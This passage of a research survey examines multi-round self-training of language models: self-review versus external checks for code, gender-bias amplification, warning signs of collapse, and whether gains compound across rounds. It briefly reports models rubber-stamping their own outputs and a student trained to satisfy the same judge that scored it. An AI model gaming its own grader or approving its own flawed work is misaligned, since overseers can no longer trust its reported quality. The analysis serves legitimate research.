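| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse, but three of the four did better with self-review than with external checks. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better without review than with either filter. The results therefore do not show that external checks are consistently better than self-review, although Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training requires external verification.

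An external check needs to test correctness, not just something that usually accompanies it. A compile check is weak because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of accepted programs ran with the compile check, up from 33% without it, but the model's benchmark score still fell by almost three-quarters. ReST-EM instead ran programs against test cases, and its models improved.

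The clearest evidence against self-review is what it accepted. By the fifth round, only 32% of the programs that passed Qwen2.5-Coder's self-review ran, no better than the 33% without any review. With the "good" or "bad" test, the model's scores for its own code also rose while correctness fell. Song, Cai and Zhao describe this as rubber-stamping and show why it makes review useless. If p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) is the chance that the reviewer accepts it, accepted programs have the distribution

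p(c) · r(c) / Σ_c′ p(c′) · r(c′)

When r is the same for everything the model writes, it cancels and leaves p(c), so training with review is identical to training without it. The rejection rate would not reveal this in this experiment, because self-review always discarded three-quarters of the programs, however little their scores differed.

### Social bias

Errors can grow even without a vote or a review, if the model already favours them and every output becomes training data. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this with gender bias in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. In each round, the model completed every biography from its first 30 tokens, and the next round continued training on the results. About half of the text in each round was therefore still written by humans.

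They then asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. Their measure of bias grows with the difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women in the same profession. This measure rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The model's existing associations between gender and profession became stronger, in opposite directions for nurses and professors.

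The sampling temperature of 0.9 may have contributed. If a model writes "she" for a nurse 90% of the time, sampling at 0.9 raises that to 92%. If each later model reproduced the proportions in its predecessor's output exactly and was sampled at the same temperature, the share would reach about 98% after five rounds.

Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias grew while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The lower perplexity does not show that the model had improved, because they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is usually easier to predict. Their better evidence comes from the first round, when the bias measure rose to 15.8 while the scores for general knowledge and recognising professions barely changed.

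When each round restarted from an earlier model, bias still increased, though less steadily. When the model wrote complete biographies after seeing three human examples, and training continued from round to round, measured bias rose to 18.8 and then returned to 13.5. By then, the model's general knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing. The model may have treated men and women more equally only because it had become worse at recognising the professions of both, so a fall in measured bias is not always an improvement.

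### Warning signs

Some signs appear too late to give advance warning. In the main run by Shafayat and colleagues, agreement and divergence jumped only as accuracy fell, though such jumps can still trigger an automatic stop and a return to an earlier saved model. High agreement alone is weak evidence of degradation, since it also occurred in the stable run on easy problems.

A widening gap between agreement and accuracy can appear earlier. In the self-graded run by Wilson and colleagues, the gap grew from 9 to 15 percentage points within 20 steps, while in the answer-key run it stayed at 9 to 10 points. Measuring the gap requires a small set of known answers, but several other signs can be tracked without one. The votes became steadily more concentrated without becoming more accurate, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% to 75%, and the randomness of the model's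 output rose sharply after step 15.

How quickly the reward levels off can indicate which models are at risk. In tests with eight training problems and correct answers, Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302. The Llama model generalised less well to new problems and also did badly with majority voting. Its reasoning more often failed to support its answers, and developers can check for this weakness before self-training begins.

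Developers can also check for a constant answer by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. This takes almost no work and needs no answer key. Comparing each final answer with the reasoning before it would catch cases like the sucrose problem, where the model calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0.

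## Do gains compound, level off or reverse over rounds?

Developers can use warning signs to detect when a loop is doing harm, but not to judge whether another round would have been worth running. In their survey, Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement only if each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". Most loops improve a model at first, but it is much harder to show that a later round helped because an earlier one had produced a better generator.

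### A definition of compounding

Suppose an earlier and a later model from the same loop each generate a training set, D_old and D_new. Both models answer the same questions, use the same filter and supply the same number of examples. Two fresh copies of one base model then train on these sets with equal computing power. If S(D) is the held-out accuracy of the model trained on D, the compounding gain is

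S(D_new) − S(D_old)

If a model trained on data from the starting model scores 58%, and one trained on data from the first-round model scores 61%, the compounding gain is 3 points. Gains compound while this difference is positive, level off when it reaches zero, and reverse when it becomes negative. Gains that compound in this sense can still shrink every round, unlike compound interest.

A rising accuracy curve is not enough to show that gains compound, because a round usually changes several things at once, including the amount of data. In the research post *generator scaling*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on its own rephrasings of a set of documents. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of rephrasings doubled, even at hundreds of rephrasings per document. A developer who released these rephrasings in ever larger batches and called each batch a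 round could plot a steady rise in accuracy, even though the model writing the rephrasings never changed.

Extra computing power can also make synthetic data look useful if the comparison doesn't account for it. In a study that did not involve self-training, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic material such as code before natural language. This extra stage never beat training on natural language alone when both had the same computing budget. When it was added on top of that budget, it helped models with little natural text, but the benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

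Some loops change the data, the training and the generator together, so the final score can't be used to determine how much the updated generator contributed. For example, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a model until its loss stops falling, then updates the generator, adds new synthetic text to the old training set and resumes training.

Choosing the best round by its test score can make accuracy appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose four rounds have the same true accuracy, and each measured score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score so far will rise by about 0.6 points on average by the second round and 1.0 by the fourth.

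A sound test of compounding therefore needs several controls:

- Both successors start from the same model and train for the same number of steps on the same quantity of accepted text.
- Both generators get the same questions and the same number of attempts. A better model solves more questions, so researchers should report separately how much of the gain comes from covering more of them.
- A further comparison spends the loop's entire sampling budget on the earlier model.
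- The later generator has not read additional human text. BoLT's comparison with frozen generators comes close to the full design but lacks this control.
- Both generators suit the student equally well. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that a model learned most from its own text, and more from a smaller relative than from a larger model with different training.
- Researchers choose settings and stopping points on problems outside the test set, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

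None of the multi-round studies below meets all of these conditions, but some of their comparisons come close.

### Gains per round in three studies

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first learned from about 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Zhong and colleagues then compared STaR, ReST-EM and their own method, HSIR, over three rounds. All three methods used known answers.

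In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemma model questions without answers, so it had to judge its own solutions. They mainly used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge which of two responses to an image is better. They gave it images and questions but no human judgements.

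| Method and test | Model | Outside information | Gain in each round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, average of MedQA and GSM8K | Qwen2.5, three sizes | Answer key and DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 1.9, 0.8, −0.2 |
| ReST-EM, same tests | Qwen2.5, three sizes | Same | 4.7, 1.9, 0.7 |
| HSIR with fine-tuning, same tests | Qwen2.5, three sizes | Same | 6.7, 1.5, 0.7 |
| HSIR with preference training, same tests | Qwen2.5, three sizes | Same | 8.4, 1.3, 1.2 |
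| Self-grading, logic puzzles | Gemma 3 4B | Questions only | 9.7, 2.6, 0.8 |
| Self-grading, MATH-500 | Gemma 3 4B | Questions only | 1.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Self-trained judge, VL-RewardBench | Llama 3.2 11B | Images and questions | 6.9, 6.9, −3.3, 5.0 |
| Self-trained judge, Multimodal RewardBench | Llama 3.2 11B | Images and questions | 2.0, 0.2, 1.7, 0.1 |

Every loop except the vision judge gained far more in its first round than in any later one. ReST-EM's gains shrank the most regularly, with each round gaining about 40% as much as the one before. If that ratio held, all further rounds together would add less than half a point. Theories of self-training predict this kind of levelling off, but three rounds are too few to distinguish between them.

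### More rounds, or more samples from the first model?

Zhong and colleagues also came close to testing compounding directly. They sampled 30 solutions per question from the starting model, as many as ReST-EM samples in three rounds of ten, and trained once on all the correct ones.

| Training | Examples in the final training set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, one round | 44,700 | 67.2% |
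| 30 solutions per question from the starting model | 132,200 | 67.4% |
| ReST-EM, two rounds | 51,000 | 69.0% |
| ReST-EM, three rounds | 53,600 | 69.7% |

Tripling the data from the starting model added only 0.3 points, while replacing that model's solutions with those of the first-round model added 1.9 points with 14% more examples. Every ReST-EM round trains the original base model afresh, so the larger gain does not come from training one model for longer. After three rounds, ReST-EM beat the single large round by 0.4 to 3.9 points on all six combinations of model and test.

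This is good evidence that gains compounded in the second round. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the later training sets were slightly larger and probably covered more questions, and Zhong and colleagues give no margins of error. But Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared extra rounds with extra samples on MATH. So with an answer key, a better model generates better training data, at least for a round or two.

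### Decline after the third round

Zhong and colleagues continued one experiment to five rounds, using the smallest Qwen model and MedQA. Accuracy rose and then fell with STaR and ReST-EM, but kept rising by smaller steps with HSIR. ReST-EM scored 41.6%, 42.8% and 45.5% in the first three rounds, so stopping there would have missed the decline.

STaR and ReST-EM may overfit to easy questions, which supply most of the correct solutions. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the MedQA training questions. For nearly 70% of the questions with no correct solution, at least one failed attempt had reached the right answer partway through. HSIR recovers some of these questions by finding a step that already states the right answer, cutting off the reasoning after it, and having the model answer from that point.

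HSIR also removes repetitive solutions, which it detects by comparing the model's internal representations of the reasoning steps. After one round on the smallest model, recovering failed attempts alone raised MedQA accuracy from 41.6% to 44.5%, and removing repetition alone raised it to 42.7%. Using both raised it to 45.3%.

Some of the recovered solutions may be unsound. On a multiple-choice question, a model that tries each option in turn may state the right one without a good reason before moving on. HSIR would then cut off the reasoning at a lucky guess. HSIR also gets more information from the answer key than ReST-EM does, because it checks intermediate steps as well as final answers.

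With fine-tuning, HSIR led ReST-EM by 2.0 points after one round and 1.6 after three, so its advantage came almost entirely from the first round. The five-round experiment suggests that HSIR also prevents or delays the later decline, but that result comes from one small model and one test.

A model's score can also level off on one test while falling on another. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with an older method that teaches a model to prefer its correct solutions to its wrong ones. The model's GSM8K score stayed between 91% and 92% for three rounds, while its MedQA score fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%. With HSIR's version of preference training, the MedQA score stayed near 53.5%. Both methods started each round from the latest model, so that alone does not explain the drop.

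### Self-grading and the answer key

Qi and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for finding the cause of a plateau. The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. Qi and colleagues then trained it to prefer answers it had mostly accepted over those it had mostly rejected. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight. After different numbers of self-graded rounds, the researchers compared the effect of one more self-graded round with that of a round using the correct answers.

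| Self-graded rounds completed | Accuracy | After one more self-graded round | After one round with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 44.1% | 52.6% |

After two self-graded rounds, a third added 0.8 points, while a round graded with the answer key added 9.3. Both used the same model and training puzzles, so the plateau must come from the model's grading rather than a limit on what it could learn from these puzzles.

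The first self-graded round was useful preparation for a round with the answer key. Together they reached 53.2%, about the same as the 53.3% from two rounds with the answer key, the second on harder puzzles. The second self-graded round did not improve this result.

Even the 0.8-point gain in the third round is doubtful. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting an answer in each round, and the scores in the table come from the threshold that did best on the test. Averaged over all four thresholds, accuracy was 39.6%, 42.2% and 42.4% after one, two and three rounds. With the threshold that worked best in the first two rounds, the third round lowered accuracy to 42.5%.

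Training also made the model a better judge, which is one requirement for gains to compound. On a balanced sample of 100 answers, it judged 55% correctly before training and 72% after one round. But the second round still gained much less than the first, perhaps because a better solver's mistakes are harder to detect, as Song and colleagues found.

Three rounds of training barely changed the share of puzzles the model could solve within 32 attempts (pass@32), which went from 78.0% to 78.8%. The training had made existing solutions more likely without adding many new ones, as expected from sharpening. There was still room for sharpening after the third round, when the model solved only 44% of puzzles on a single attempt.

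Larger models can be better judges. Qi and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model criticise and revise its own answers before training on them. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 2 points from self-grading, compared with 13 from the answer key, so size is not the only factor. The Gemma experiment lasted only one round, so it doesn't show whether gains compound.

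### The vision judges

Lin, Hu and colleagues had a model generate pairs of responses in which one was probably better. For questions with short answers, the model paired its most common answer with a different one. For image descriptions, it paired an original description with a copy in which it had inserted errors. In each round, the current judge compared the pairs and explained its choices. They kept the judge's reasoning for training only if it picked the intended winner regardless of which response came first.

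Over four rounds, the judge's score rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Random choice between two responses would score about 50%, so the final judge was only slightly better than chance overall. With 5,211 pairs, a Multimodal RewardBench score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gains of 0.2 and 0.1 points in the second and fourth rounds are too small to be evidence of improvement.

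Scores improved over several rounds, but too unevenly to show whether the gains were shrinking. Lin, Hu and colleagues also used these two benchmarks to decide when to stop, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic. The base model supplied the pairs and so determined which response counted as better. This limits the loop, because the labels the judge had to match did not improve between rounds, even if its reasoning did.

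### Evidence from pretraining

Most multi-round studies fine-tune models on questions and answers. Compounding gains would matter more in pretraining, because it shapes nearly everything a model can do. Several studies look at pretraining, but they test different things.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a chapter of Zitong Yang's thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), tests one round of self-training without a stronger model. A model learns how documents in a human corpus relate to one another, then uses these relations to write new documents for training. The theory is similar to that of latent thoughts, in that related documents share a hidden concept, which a model must implicitly infer to write one document from another. Yang reports that a model can improve its own pretraining from a fixed amount of human text, without learning from an instruction-tuned model. The experiments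 match computing power between runs, one of the main conditions for a sound test. But they cover only one round, so they don't show whether the improved model would write better documents than its predecessor.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) also test one round of *Self-Improving Pretraining*, but with help from much stronger models. The student, a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, writes several continuations of a passage, and a fixed judge model selects which ones training should make more probable. In some experiments, another model also rewrites the original text. The stronger models were a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

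After training for quality, the student's continuations beat the original model's 86.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% after continued ordinary pretraining. However, GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and this test, using the same instructions, so the student had been trained to satisfy the judge that scored it. The average over eight standard tests, which do not depend on that judge, rose by a more modest 3.2 points, from 47.6 to 50.8.

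Tan and colleagues imagine a cycle in which each finished model helps to train the next. Their experiments do not test this, because the helper models came from outside the cycle. When the researchers removed the judge and trained the student on one continuation it had written for each passage, its output degenerated into meaningless strings, and it won only 2.0% of comparisons.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models for several rounds on text the models had generated, without using a stronger model. They tried different prompts and filters, but neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks improved at any model size. They conclude that collapse is inherent in naive recursive training, and that reported successes probably depend on carefully designed procedures that bring in outside intelligence.

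Their experiments are strong evidence against the simplest loop, but their conclusion about all successes goes beyond the results. Yang's method needs no stronger model, although people designed its procedure and it relies on human documents. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* also found gains from self-generated text without task prompts, rewards or a teacher. Whether a loop is "naive" depends partly on the definition, so asking what each round takes from outside the model is more informative.

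*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no human text. A generator writes computer programs, and a second model learns to predict their output. The generator gets a higher reward for programs that match what the second model is currently learning. The second model's loss on natural data fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power, part of which went into additional rounds. The loop does get outside information, because running the programs determines their correct output. More rounds also meant more training, so the falling loss does not by itself show that gains compound.

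The largest multi-round experiment with latent thoughts still appears to be BoLT's. It trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model over four rounds, and the version that added new text each round used 7.7 billion tokens of human text. As of December 2026, no replication or larger version of the full loop seems to have been published. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained larger models, with 8 billion parameters, on latent thoughts. But their study and the one by Kim and colleagues both used a separate model to write the thoughts and ran only one round, so neither shows whether a model trained on thoughts writes better ones.

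### Finding the cause of a plateau

When a training loop stops improving the model, researchers can change one part of the loop, as in the comparison with an answer key, and see whether the model's score changes.

On MedQA, gains from ReST-EM levelled off after the second round. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.2% after one round and 65.3% after both two and three. The same model scored 74.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the training questions, so neither its size nor the test can explain the plateau. HSIR reached 68.7% with fine-tuning, using the same starting solutions and answer key as ReST-EM, so part of the gap to 74.0% came from the method. The rest probably reflects medical knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's solutions that the smaller model could not generate and an answer key does not supply.

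The same model's plateau on GSM8K probably has more to do with the test. The self-training methods that ran for three rounds ended between 87.5% and 92.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's solutions brought the model to only 87.8%. With so few problems left to solve, small gains are hard to detect. BoLT's few-shot score on MATH is another example, since it levelled off after three rounds while the score after fine-tuning kept rising.

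The smallest Gemma model in the puzzle experiments, with 1 billion parameters, was most likely limited by its size. It started at 7.8%, gained at most 0.6 points from self-grading, and reached only 12.5% with the answer key, still far behind the larger models. New questions made little difference for the 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 44.8% when its second self-graded round used puzzles with four or five people, and 43.3% when that round repeated the easier puzzles, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

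How much a model gains from self-training can depend more on the solutions it first learned from than on its starting accuracy. Zhong and colleagues prepared two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for MedQA. They trained one on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the other on solutions that Qwen wrote itself after seeing three of DeepSeek-R1's as examples. The two copies started at almost the same accuracy, 49.0% and 48.7%, but after one round of ReST-EM the first had gained 6.2 points and the second 1.1.
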